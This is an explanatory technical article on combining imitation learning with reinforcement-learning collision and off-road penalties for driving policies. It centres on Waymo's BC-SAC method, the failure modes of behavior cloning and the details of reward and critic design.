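# Combining imitation learning with reinforcement learning collision penalties for driving policies

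## Imitation, reinforcement learning and how a driving policy is trained

A driving policy is the part of an automated car's software that turns a description of the road and traffic into steering and acceleration. Imitation learning (IL) trains the policy to reproduce recorded human driving. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains it by trial and error, usually in a simulator, using a score for how well it drives. Combined methods use the human recordings to teach normal driving and add penalties for events such as collisions or leaving the road.

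Behavior cloning (BC), the simplest kind of imitation, is still the dominant way to train driving policies, according to the survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage recipe in which a policy gains basic competence by copying human drivers and is then refined with other signals, including rewards. In an early large-scale test of combining imitation with reward, researchers at Google and the robotaxi company Waymo trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, using a method they named BC-SAC (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022, *Imitation Is Not Enough*). In the hardest test scenarios, the policy failed over a third less often than policies trained only by imitation.

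### State, action and policy in one scene

A single scene can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A car has to pass a van double-parked on a narrow city street, and a pedestrian may step out from behind the van. Lu and colleagues show a similar simulated case, in which an imitation policy hits a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while the BC-SAC policy leaves enough room.

Something similar happened in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice opening the US road-safety regulator's investigation, a child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and a driverless Waymo car struck the child, causing minor injuries. The federal crash investigators' preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), differs on one detail,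 placing the SUV in a queue of cars at a stop sign. Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also claims, based on its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The crash shows that this kind of scene does occur, but it isn't evidence for or against any training method, because none of these accounts covers how Waymo trained the car.

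The state, *s*, describes the scene at one instant. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), a simulator that Waymo built for driving research, uses a typical version. It includes the position, heading, velocity and size of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, the color of the traffic lights, the edges of the road and its lanes, and the paths the car could take. The policy may receive only part of this information, which engineers call partial observability. This matters a lot beside the van, because the car's sensors detect only a large parked object until the pedestrian emerges. Any caution before then has to be a response to the van itself.

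The action, *a*, is two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. The simulator uses them in a simple model of how a car moves to compute where the car will be at the next step. The policy, π(a | s), gives a probability for each action in each state. As the car approaches the van, the policy might put most of the probability on easing left while slowing a little, and a small remainder on holding course.

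### What cloning can learn from the scene

Behavior cloning starts from a dataset *D* of states paired with the action that the human driver took in each. Driving logs usually record where the car went, not what the driver did with the wheel and pedals. Lu and colleagues therefore worked backwards, solving at each step for the steering and acceleration that would have brought their simulated car closest to the next recorded position. Training then adjusts the policy to

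maximize E[ log π(a | s) ], averaged over the pairs (s, a) in D.

Training raises the probability that the policy gives to the human's action. The logarithm heavily penalizes the policy for giving that action a very low probability. An example contributes −0.69 to the average if the policy gave the human's action a probability of 0.5, and −4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

A cloned policy trained on enough recordings of cars passing double-parked vans can learn how far drivers move over, how much they slow down and when they let oncoming traffic through first. Much of the appeal of cloning is that nobody has to write these habits down as rules, since many of them are hard to state.

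The imitation objective has no term for collisions. In the cloning baseline that Lu and colleagues trained, the policy chose among 217 discrete actions, which combined 31 steering values with 7 accelerations. The score depends only on the probability the policy gives to the action the human took. Two policies that each give that action 90% get the same score for that state, even if one puts the remaining 10% on braking slightly harder and the other puts it on steering into a van. Recordings of careful drivers also contain few examples of what happens when the clearance is too small, so the data do little to teach the policy the difference.

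### What reinforcement learning can learn from it

RL needs a reward, a number that the designers attach to each step of driving. For this scene they might choose −1 when the car hits something and 0 otherwise; a negative reward of this sort is a penalty. The return adds up the rewards of a whole drive, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones. The objective is to

maximize E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ],

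where the average runs over starting scenes, over the policy's own random choices and over whatever happens in response to them.

The discount factor, γ, controls how far ahead a penalty can influence an action. Lu and colleagues used γ = 0.92. If each step lasts 1/15 of a second, matching the sampling rate of their driving data, the penalty for a collision one second away counts for about 29% of its full weight, and for one two seconds away, about 8%. With γ = 0.99, the two-second figure would be about 74%. A small change in γ can therefore determine whether a collision penalty affects how the car approaches a hazard or only what it does just before impact.

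Suppose that a pedestrian steps out in one simulated run in twenty, and that a fast, close pass always hits the pedestrian when this happens. Before discounting, the fast pass then has an average return of −0.05, while a slower, wider pass averages 0. RL can find this difference by trying both, even if no human driver in the data ever came near such an accident, but only if the simulator produces pedestrians who step out.

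The same reward is useless for most other aspects of driving. A policy that stops behind the van forever also scores 0, as does one that weaves past it at walking pace. Lu and colleagues point out that a policy trained with RL alone may be technically safe but still drive unnaturally, or get stuck where progress depends on behaving as other drivers expect. Designers can add terms for progress, comfort and traffic rules, but then they have to decide how to weight each one, and designing a good reward for driving as a whole is still an open problem.

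### Actor and critic

A collision penalty is not much use by itself because it comes at the moment of contact, and the mistake usually happened earlier. Many RL algorithms handle this with two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic, Q(s, a), estimates the return if the car takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the current policy.

Training reduces the squared difference between the critic's estimate at one step and the reward just received plus its discounted estimate at the next step, r + γQ(s′, a′). This carries the penalty back to earlier steps. In a run where the car can no longer avoid the pedestrian, the action at the moment of contact has a value of −1, the action one step before it −0.92, and the action two steps before it about −0.85. Earlier, when a collision is possible but not certain, the critic averages over the runs that end in a collision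 and the runs that don't. After enough runs, it assigns a lower value to driving fast and close to the van, even before anyone has appeared.

The actor's update then shifts probability toward actions with a higher estimated value. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes this as alternating between policy evaluation, which improves the critic, and policy improvement, which changes the actor. In the family of algorithms it describes, both draw on a replay buffer, a store of past driving steps, so the computer does not have to simulate new driving for every update. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the RL algorithm inside BC-SAC, also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions, so that it keeps trying alternatives. BC-SAC adds the cloning objective to the actor's update.

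This training depends on the critic's value estimates being roughly right. If the critic's training data included few pedestrians coming out from behind a van, its estimate for that situation is unreliable, but the actor will still learn from it.

### Open loop, closed loop and log replay

Cloning normally trains in open loop. The policy proposes an action for a recorded state and training compares it with the human's action, but the proposal never moves the car. Suppose the policy steers slightly too far toward the van, enough to bring the car ten centimeters closer. In open-loop training, this error adds slightly to the loss, and the next example starts from where the human was. In closed-loop training, the car is ten centimeters closer at the next step, and the policy has to continue from there. Errors can add up, but the policy also gets practice in correcting them. Every policy runs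 in closed loop on the road, so one trained only in open loop can drift into states unlike those in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift.

Most closed-loop training happens in simulation, although training on real streets would be the most realistic. Zhang and colleagues give the reasons: changing the software on the fly without verification is dangerous, deliberately exposing a car to critical situations is unethical, and rare events take too long to occur. In simulation, someone has to decide how the other road users behave.

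The simplest option is log replay, in which the simulator loads a real recording, lets the policy drive one car and moves all other road users along their recorded paths. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that tests policies this way, lists realistic trajectories, reproducibility and efficiency as advantages, but notes that the other road users don't react to the policy's car. Lu and colleagues also used log replay. They argued that it keeps the other road users' behavior human-like, that the imitation term discourages the policy from straying far from the recording, and that ten-second segments leave little time for the simulation to diverge from the recording.

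When the van scene is replayed from the log, the pedestrian steps out at the recorded moment whatever the car does. If the policy arrives two seconds earlier than the human did, it may pass before the pedestrian steps out, or the pedestrian may walk into the side of a car that anyone would have seen. Slowing down can also lead to a collision, because the replayed car behind keeps to its recorded speed. Lu and colleagues illustrate a case in which a policy trained by RL alone slows in an intersection and is hit from behind, but log replay cannot show whether a real driver would have braked.

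Simulators can make the other road users react instead. Fu and colleagues include rule-based drivers that follow their recorded path but adjust their speed to the gap and relative speed of whatever is directly ahead. This prevents many rear collisions, but Fu and colleagues also found that RL can overfit to simulated drivers. A policy may learn, for instance, that the car behind always brakes in time. *DriveZero* (2026), a recent system for driving from camera images, first trains a teacher policy entirely by RL, using human logs only for the teacher's starting scenes and destinations. The simulator mixes replayed, rule-based and learned road users and runs up to 196,608 worlds in parallel. A later stage transfers the teacher's driving behavior to a second policy that works from cameras alone.

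### Rewards inferred from human driving

A third option, besides copying actions and writing a reward by hand, is to train the policy with RL on a reward inferred from human driving. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behavior. Adversarial methods such as MGAIL (model-based generative adversarial imitation learning) train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the policy's driving from the expert's, and train the policy to make the two harder to tell apart. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses no discriminator and rewards the policy more the closer it stays to the recorded human's position and speed. Beside the van, any of these methods would favor a pass that looks like a human one, and because training runs in closed loop, the policy also learns to get back to such a pass after an error. Hitting the pedestrian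 is penalized only as much as the inferred reward happens to penalize it. *DriveMLP* also adds a hand-written rule, though, which ends the run with a fixed penalty if the car hits something, leaves the drivable area or strays too far from the recording.

The table below adapts the classification of Lu and colleagues and adds one family, offline RL. Offline RL attaches rewards to a fixed set of recorded driving, which need not come from experts, and learns from it without a simulator. In the table, an explicit reward is one that the designers wrote themselves.

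| Method family | Uses demonstrations | Trains in closed loop | Uses an explicit reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Yes | No | No | The cloning baseline of Lu and colleagues |
| Inverse RL and adversarial imitation | Yes | Yes | No | MGAIL |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes | The teacher policy in *DriveZero* |
| Offline RL | Recorded driving, expert or not | No | Yes | Conservative Q-learning |
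| Imitation combined with RL | Yes | Yes | Yes | BC-SAC |

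## Why policies trained only on demonstrations fail in rare situations

Adding a hand-written reward to imitation learning complicates training, so it is only worthwhile if imitating human drivers has faults that more imitation wouldn't fix. Imitation policies can usually handle ordinary driving. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a policy to imitate about 60 days of Waymo driving, and in simulation it followed lanes and stopped at stop signs and red lights. It did badly when a parked car blocked its way or when it started a curve away from the center of its lane. Lu and colleagues likewise ranked scenarios by difficulty and found that imitation policies failed most in the hardest ones.

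Policies trained only on demonstrations fail in rare situations for at least five reasons. More recordings of human driving would reduce some of these problems, but others arise because the recordings lack information the policy needs.

### Small errors that compound

Covariate shift lets small errors grow. Once a cloned policy has steered slightly too close to the double-parked van, it has few examples to guide its next action, and a second error can follow. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell put a limit on how bad this can get. Suppose that a drive lasts T steps, that each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and that the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε, measured in the states that the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost of a drive, π the cloned policy and π* the expert, then

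J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The T² factor arises because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability of about ε. In the worst case, the car then stays in unfamiliar states and incurs the maximum loss at each of up to T remaining steps.

With T = 100 steps (about seven seconds at 15 steps per second) and ε = 0.001, the bound allows an extra cost of 100² × 0.001 = 10. If each mistake affected only the step in which it happened, the extra cost would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Doubling the length of the drive would quadruple the first figure to 40 but only double the second to 0.2.

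A given policy may do much better than the bound, but some problems come close to it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which each prediction depends on the one before it. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the formula for that example gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss can keep the policy's shortfall relative to the expert growing in proportion to T rather than quadratically. Their result requires that the same network acts at every step, the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and the network can represent the expert's policy exactly. Driving policies usually meet the first condition, but the other two are doubtful for human drivers, who vary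 from day to day and react to things that the car's software never receives. When the expert acts with some randomness, Foster and colleagues found that the growth is again quadratic in the worst case, but not where the expert could easily recover from a bad action.

The usual sign of covariate shift is a policy that imitates demonstrations accurately but drives poorly. *Sequence of Expert* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) reports this in recent planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving. The planners that best matched human driving in open loop often did not drive best in closed loop. During training, open-loop accuracy improved steadily while closed-loop scores fluctuated, often peaking early.

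The remedy is to train the policy on states that it reaches itself. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues proposed, the policy drives, an expert labels each state it visited with the right action, and training repeats on the enlarged dataset. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the policy's own states. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the example gives 0.1 again.

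The value of u is small only if the expert can recover from a mistake. A driver can usually recover when the car has drifted within its lane, but when the car is about to hit a pedestrian, even a perfect driver may not be able to prevent the collision. In the worst case u is as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. DAgger is also difficult for the human expert, who has to supply quick control inputs without controlling the vehicle (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, 2021). Engineers can avoid this difficulty by generating artificial deviations or by imitating in closed loop in a simulator.

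### Too few hard cases

Cloning minimizes the average loss over the training examples, which rare events hardly affect. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out in one training example in 10,000, and that the policy gives the human driver's braking action a probability of 0.01. Raising that probability to 0.5 would improve the average log-probability by about 0.0004. Raising the probability of the human's action from 0.500 to 0.501 in all the other examples would improve it by 0.002, five times as much. If the network has limited capacity or training time, training will therefore tend to improve ordinary driving first.

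*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to measure the problem. It used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to train camera-based policies to copy a scripted driver that had access to the simulator's internal data. In its NoCrash benchmark, a trip is successful only if the car arrives in time without a serious collision. In the town used for training, the best policy succeeded on 97% of trips through empty streets and 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, the figures were 90% and 24%.

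More data of the same kind didn't help much. Codevilla and colleagues compared policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions, including dense traffic. They attribute this to the extra hours being mostly routine driving, so variety grew more slowly than volume. However, the training town had only 2.9 km of road, and a fleet of real cars would encounter much more variety. The experiment is good evidence that hours are a poor measure of coverage, but it doesn't show when more data would stop helping a large fleet.

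In tasks with traffic, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the examples, could shift the success rate by up to 42%. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about a method, especially in hard cases.

One remedy is to select hard recordings and train on more of them. Lu and colleagues found that every method they tried did best when trained on the hardest 10% of their data. With only the hardest 1%, about 40,000 ten-second segments, cloning did significantly worse than with the hardest 10% or the full set. They think this is because cloning needs a lot of data to infer what drivers prefer. BC-SAC, which also learned from penalties, performed well on the smaller set.

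Choosing which demonstrations to train on also can't supply examples that nobody recorded. Waymo's blog post on ChauffeurNet, *Learning to Drive*, explains that expert drivers don't get into near-collisions or climb curbs to show a network how to recover.

### Causal confusion

A cloned policy can predict the human's actions well from cues that don't cause those actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that receives the whole camera image, including the dashboard, can learn to brake when the light is on. It does well on recordings because the light and the braking nearly always coincide. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it has no cue to start braking.

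A policy trained only on demonstrations can drive worse when it gets more information. De Haan and colleagues reproduce a comparison by Wang and colleagues, who trained two cloned policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that differed only in whether they received the car's recent path. The policy with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). When driving, however, it covered about half the distance of the other policy and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. Both collision averages have a wide spread, so the ratio between them is uncertain.

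Codevilla and colleagues found a related failure they call the inertia problem. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary at the next instant, for example while it waits at a red light. The policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it sometimes stops and never sets off again. The share of trips that failed this way rose with the amount of training data.

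Both teams tried to break the false link. De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could drive with any subset of its inputs hidden, then worked out which inputs to keep by asking an expert or by comparing the rewards earned when driving with different subsets. Codevilla and colleagues made the network also estimate the car's speed from the camera image, so it would rely less on the speedometer reading. In the new town and weather, this raised success from 66% to 90% in empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck.

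Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal diagnosis. They argue that the network in de Haan and colleagues' experiments can observe everything that influenced the expert, so there is no hidden cause. On their view, plain cloning would learn the right rule from unlimited data that covered every situation, including cars that should brake while the light is off. The failure would then be another form of covariate shift, made worse by limited data or a limited network. Both accounts describe the same symptom but differ on whether better data could be enough to fix it. The inertia result doesn't settle the question, because the extra hours in that experiment added little variety.

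### A loss that ignores consequences

As the van example showed, the cloning objective has no term for collisions. A loss based on distance from the human's path has the same flaw, because it penalizes a car that is 20 cm too far to the right equally whether it is beside an empty curb or a pedestrian.

The imitation loss does not account for how much harm an error causes. This would not matter if the policy copied the human driver perfectly, but any real policy makes errors, and training on this loss does not shift them toward situations where they do little harm. More demonstrations can reduce the total error without fixing that. A policy with this problem scores well on average distance from the human path but still hits things.

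ChauffeurNet was an early attempt to fix the problem without reinforcement learning. The network received a top-down drawing of the road, traffic and planned route, and predicted the car's next ten positions over two seconds. Bansal and colleagues first trained it to imitate human driving and then made several changes.

ChauffeurNet first bent recorded paths by moving the middle up to half a meter in each direction, turning the car by up to 60 degrees, and drawing a smooth curve back to the original destination. These examples demonstrated recovery, and some of the bent paths ran into other cars or off the road.

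Bansal and colleagues then added supervised losses for overlap between the car's predicted position and other road users, and for any part of the car that left the road. The collision loss needed the bent paths to supply collisions, because the recordings contained no real ones and the loss would have had almost nothing to penalize once the network could copy them well. Finally, the team switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples, so that only the other losses counted. Throughout, they hid the car's past positions in half of the examples to stop the network from simply continuing its previous motion.

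Each version was tested in 20 variations of each situation. When the car started a curve off-center, the purely cloned policy never recovered. Adding bent paths let it recover in the half of cases with lower starting speeds, and the versions that also reduced the weight of imitation recovered every time. When a parked car blocked the way, the last version, which switched imitation off for half of the examples, hit it in 10% of cases. Every other version hit it about half the time, including those that had the collision loss. One of these halved the weight of imitation in every example and did no better than the rest, so the improvement came from switching imitation off completely for some examples.

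The final policy wasn't better at everything. It sometimes tried to overtake a slow car and grazed the edge of the road. It also matched recorded driving less closely than the purely cloned policy did, even though it drove far better. Waymo ran it on a real minivan at a private test track. With only 20 variations per situation, the results demonstrate the idea but can't give a reliable estimate of risk.

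Waymo says Bansal and colleagues left out RL because it would have required an accurate model of how other road users behave, but they expected that rare and highly interactive situations, such as merging, might need it. A policy that drives in simulation makes its own errors, which can include ones that engineers would not think to create by altering a recorded path.

### The imitation gap

In the examples so far, the human's action was the right one to copy, but it may not be when the human saw or heard something that the car's sensors miss. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) describes a car that has to drive in fog after learning from recordings made in clear weather. The human could see far ahead and drove fast. The car should slow down, but no recording shows anyone doing so.

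Grislain and colleagues isolated the effect in a small maze. The expert always knew where the goal was and went straight to it, while the imitator could see only its immediate surroundings. The imitator had to search for the goal, and cloning did badly because the demonstrations never included searching. When the expert and imitator had the same view, whether full or restricted, cloning learned an optimal policy.

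For driving, Grislain and colleagues used Waymax and recordings of real traffic. They trained policies on 152,808 scenarios, chosen mostly because the car's path crossed someone else's, and tested them on 44,097 others, each about nine seconds long. One policy received the full recorded scene and the others received a degraded version of it. For each policy, they compared cloning alone with cloning plus RL. The RL reward was −1 for every step in which the car overlapped another vehicle and −1 for every step off the road. The RL loss had a weight of 0.05, and the cloning loss had a weight of 1.

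The table gives their results, averaged over three training runs. In each cell, the first figure is for cloning alone and the second for cloning with the penalty.

| What the policy could see | Scenarios with a collision (%) | Steps in collision (%) | Scenarios with the car off the road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recorded scene | 22.24 → 21.17 | 5.06 → 4.80 | 7.78 → 6.69 |
| Noisy estimate of its own position | 22.26 → 20.94 | 5.02 → 4.66 | 8.73 → 7.25 |
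| Other vehicles hidden 70% of the time | 23.00 → 21.70 | 5.30 → 4.95 | 7.96 → 6.85 |
| Circle of 6 m radius | 23.47 → 22.73 | 5.31 → 5.09 | 5.73 → 4.49 |
| Circle of 4 m radius | 24.30 → 24.25 | 5.45 → 5.28 | 7.18 → 4.28 |
| 120-degree cone reaching 4 m | 25.16 → 24.65 | 5.73 → 3.70 | 8.34 → 7.00 |

Every figure improved, but most of the gains were small. Under full observation, the penalty prevented about one collision scenario in twenty, and more than a fifth of scenarios still contained a collision. The share of steps in which the policy overlapped another vehicle fell most with the narrow cone, by about a third. The share of scenarios with a collision hardly changed there, and Grislain and colleagues don't mark that change as significant.

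These results are weaker evidence about the imitation gap than the maze results. If the gap were the main reason the penalty helps, the benefit should grow as the view shrinks. But the improvement in the share of scenarios with a collision fell from 1.07 percentage points with the full scene to 0.05 with the four-meter circle. The improvement for leaving the road fits the idea better, rising from 1.09 to 2.90 points. Grislain and colleagues argue that even the full recorded scene lacks things human drivers notice, such as the sound of a horn. That is plausible, but a penalty would also help a policy with no gap, because the cloning loss doesn't penalize collisions, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

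*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) tested the gap between expert and learner by changing the expert. In CARLA, policies that drive from sensors often learn from a scripted expert that knows the exact position and speed of everything nearby. Nguyen and colleagues stopped their expert from reacting to road users that the learner's cameras couldn't show. They also made it slow down at night and in heavy rain, and leave wider margins where the learner would have to guess another car's speed.

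Training a policy on the same amount of data from the changed expert raised the policy's driving score from 22.51 to 34.05 on Longest6 v2, a set of routes about 2 km long. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that falls with each infraction. The expert's own score stayed the same, so the change made it easier to learn from but not a better driver. Part of the gain may come from the expert's general caution rather than from the matched view. On a benchmark with much shorter routes, the policy's score rose only from 83.56 to 84.94.

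This remedy doesn't require RL, but it requires an expert that engineers can reprogram. If the demonstrations come from recorded human drivers, engineers would instead have to add the missing sensors to the car or give the policy another source of information about what it should do.

### Which failures more recordings could cure

Whether more recordings would help depends partly on what the network can represent. Spencer and colleagues show that if the network can reproduce the expert exactly from its own inputs, enough data can in principle remove its errors. Compounding mistakes, neglected rare cases and misleading cues would then all diminish. The loss would still not account for the consequences of errors, but this would matter less because few errors would remain.

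If the network can't match the expert exactly, some error persists, and its effect depends on which states the recordings cover. Spencer and colleagues consider a middle case in which the expert occasionally visits every state that the policy will reach. In that case, training with the existing recordings and an accurate simulator can limit the performance gap between the policy and the expert to growing in proportion to T, the number of time steps, without querying the expert again. They suspect that many real problems are like this. Drifting within a lane is a plausible example, since human drivers drift too.

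Recordings of careful driving contain almost no examples of the last half-second before a car hits a pedestrian, and collecting more careful driving adds few. Spencer and colleagues conclude that when demonstrations lack coverage like this, error growth proportional to T², where T is the number of time steps, is unavoidable in the worst case unless the learner can consult the expert again.

More recordings also don't close the imitation gap, because the recorded drivers still see and hear things that the car doesn't. Spencer and colleagues accept that hidden influences on the expert cause failures even with unlimited data. To address both near-collisions and the imitation gap, training needs information from outside the demonstrations. One source is a simulator that records what the policy hits when it drives.

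## How BC-SAC combines cloning with collision and off-road penalties

BC-SAC gets the missing information from a simulator. The policy drives through recorded scenes in log replay, and two penalties are based on how close it comes to other vehicles and to the edge of the road. The critic learns to predict those penalties, and the actor learns from both the critic and recorded driving. Robotics researchers had already built similar combinations, so Lu and colleagues don't claim to have invented this one. They aimed to try it on a large amount of real driving data with a very simple reward.

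### The actor's objective

Training adjusts the actor, π, to

maximize E[ Q(s, a) + H(π(· | s)) ] + λ E[ log π(a | s) ].

The first average covers the states the policy reaches in simulation and the actions it chooses there. Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate of the return. H is the entropy, the average of −log π(a | s), which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. The second average covers the states and actions in the expert dataset *D* and is the ordinary cloning objective. The constant λ sets the weight of the cloning objective.

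A simplified choice between two actions illustrates how the terms interact. Suppose that the human held course beside the van, but the critic rates easing left 2 points higher. With only the critic and the entropy term, the best policy holds course with a probability of 0.12. With the human example and λ = 1, that probability rises to 0.50. If the critic rated the two actions equally, the figures would be 0.50 and 0.78. (All of this assumes that the state is equally common in both averages.)

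The cloning term therefore keeps pulling the policy toward the human's action even after the critic has found a better one. In the same example, if the critic rated the human's action 10 points worse, the best policy would still choose it about 12% of the time, because log π(a | s) falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. This pull does little harm if the recorded drivers nearly always acted sensibly. *DAP* (2025), a later planner that also adds a cloning loss to SAC, gives more weight to the expert actions that its critic values highly.

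The balance between imitation and reward shifts from state to state because the imitation term is averaged over states in the human dataset, while the reward term is averaged over states the policy visits in simulation. λ is the same everywhere, and BC-SAC does not measure how familiar a state is. On a normal approach to the van, the dataset contains human actions and the policy also drives there in simulation, so both terms act. Once the car is 30 cm from the van and pointing at it, there are almost no human examples, so the critic supplies nearly all of the training signal. On their project page, Lu and colleagues describe this as the policy falling back on the reward where it has no demonstrations.

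The fallback is only a tendency, though. One network chooses the actions in all states, so a cloning update for ordinary driving also changes what the policy does in unusual situations. The critic also needs training data from those situations.

### The critic's update

BC-SAC leaves SAC's critic unchanged. For a step in which the car took action *a* in state *s*, received reward *r* and arrived in state *s′*, training computes a target

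y = r + γ E[ Q̄(s′, a′) − log π(a′ | s′) ],

where the current policy supplies the next action, a′. It then reduces the squared error (Q(s, a) − y)². Q̄ is a target network, a copy of the critic that this update leaves alone, so that the critic isn't chasing its own latest change. With r = −0.6, Q̄ = −3, log π = 0.5 and γ = 0.92, for example, the target is −0.6 + 0.92 × (−3 − 0.5) = −3.82.

This update doesn't measure resemblance to human driving. The critic's value estimates account for future penalties and the randomness of future actions, while cloning affects only the action in the current state. The critic therefore doesn't assign a lower value to an action because it leads to awkward but safe driving two seconds later.

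Lu and colleagues use a double critic, two networks that estimate the same value, each with its own target copy. The usual reason is that training pushes the actor toward actions the critic overrates, and taking the lower of the two estimates limits this effect.

Anyone rebuilding the method also has to decide how heavily to weight the entropy. SAC normally multiplies it by a number called the temperature, and *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) notes that a temperature of zero gives the ordinary RL objective. Lu and colleagues' equations have no temperature, which amounts to setting it to 1, and their list of hyperparameters doesn't include one. The choice matters because the penalties are so small. If steering and acceleration each range from −1 to 1, a policy that narrows its actions from completely random to a standard deviation of 0.1 loses about 3 points of entropy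 per step, three times the penalty for touching another car.

### The two penalties

With the default settings, the reward at each step is the sum of

R_collision = min(d − 1, 0) and

R_off-road = clip(−1 − e, −2, 0).

The distance *d* is measured in meters between the closest points of the car and the nearest other vehicle, and *e* is the signed distance from the car to the nearest road edge, negative on the road and positive off it. The clip function replaces any value below −2 with −2 and any value above 0 with 0. The 1 in each formula is an adjustable offset that makes the penalty start one meter before contact or the road edge.

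| Situation | Collision term | Off-road term | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m from another vehicle, far from the edge | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 m inside the edge, no vehicle nearby | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 m outside the edge, no vehicle nearby | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.4 m from another vehicle and 0.5 m inside the edge | −0.6 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Touching another vehicle, far from the edge | −1 | 0 | −1 |
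| 3 m outside the edge, no vehicle nearby | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The penalty at each step is at most 1 for a collision and at most 2 for leaving the road. Neither penalty depends on speed, so a parking-lot bump and a high-speed crash get the same penalty at each step. A car one meter off the road gets the same penalty as one three meters off. The caps also mean that a car squeezed between a vehicle and a curb can get a slightly higher reward for hitting the vehicle than for leaving the road. Touching the vehicle while well inside the road has a penalty of 1 per step, compared with 1.1 for going 10 cm over the edge for the same number of steps.

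Because the penalties add up over time, staying close to an object for a while can bring a larger total penalty than hitting it briefly. At 15 steps per second, spending two seconds 0.7 m from a parked van adds a penalty of 30 × 0.3 = 9 before discounting. Touching the van for a third of a second adds 5, plus the penalty from the approach. People often pass parked cars with less than a meter to spare on narrow streets, and only the cloning term encourages the policy to do the same.

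Lu and colleagues define *d* using other vehicles only, although elsewhere they describe the offset as keeping the car away from nearby objects, and their test counts a collision with any object as a failure. A rebuilt version would need to include pedestrians in *d* explicitly, or the person behind the van would add nothing to the penalty. It would also need careful rules for when a simulated drive ends. The reward is never above zero, so if a crash ended the drive with no further penalty, the policy could get a higher total reward by crashing early.

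### Moving the car and recovering the human's actions

The simulator moves the car with a kinematic bicycle model, which treats it as having one front wheel that steers and one rear wheel that doesn't. In the standard form, which *Using Buckingham's π Theorem for Multi-System Learning Transfer* (2023) sets out, position (x, y), heading θ and speed *v* change at the rates

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = v tan δ / l, dv/dt = a,

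where δ is the steering angle, *l* the distance between the axles and *a* the acceleration. A car with 3 m between its axles that travels at 10 m/s with its wheels turned by 5 degrees changes heading by about 17 degrees per second. In a fifteenth of a second it moves 67 cm and turns about 1.1 degrees. The model ignores skidding, but it does stop the policy from avoiding a penalty by sliding sideways.

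Lu and colleagues infer the human's steering and acceleration from recorded positions. They choose the values that minimize the mean squared error between the four corners of the simulated car and their recorded positions at the next step. Comparing corners puts position and heading errors on the same scale, in meters. For example, a heading error of 1 degree moves the front corners of a five-meter car by roughly 4 cm.

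Other Waymo work recovers actions differently. The Waymax simulator calculates acceleration and curvature from two consecutive states. Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, define the action as the change from one state to the next, so subtracting one recorded state from the next gives it exactly. Their MGAIL policy can therefore choose movements that a real car can't make, and they rely on a separate controller to carry out its actions.

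With the bicycle model, the recorded movement doesn't always determine the action. *Unlocking Efficient Vehicle Dynamics Modeling via Analytic World Models* (2025) warns that inverting the model may not be one-to-one. For example, when a car is stopped at a red light, every steering angle gives the same next position, so the recovered steering is arbitrary, and cloning would teach the policy to copy it.

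### The networks

The actor, the double critic and its target each have their own encoder, a Transformer network that turns the scene into a list of numbers. The inputs include vehicle states, points along the road, traffic lights and the route to follow. The encoder processes each kind of input separately and then merges them, a design Lu and colleagues took from Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues' policy. Two layers of 256 units then turn the encoder's output into a value or an action.

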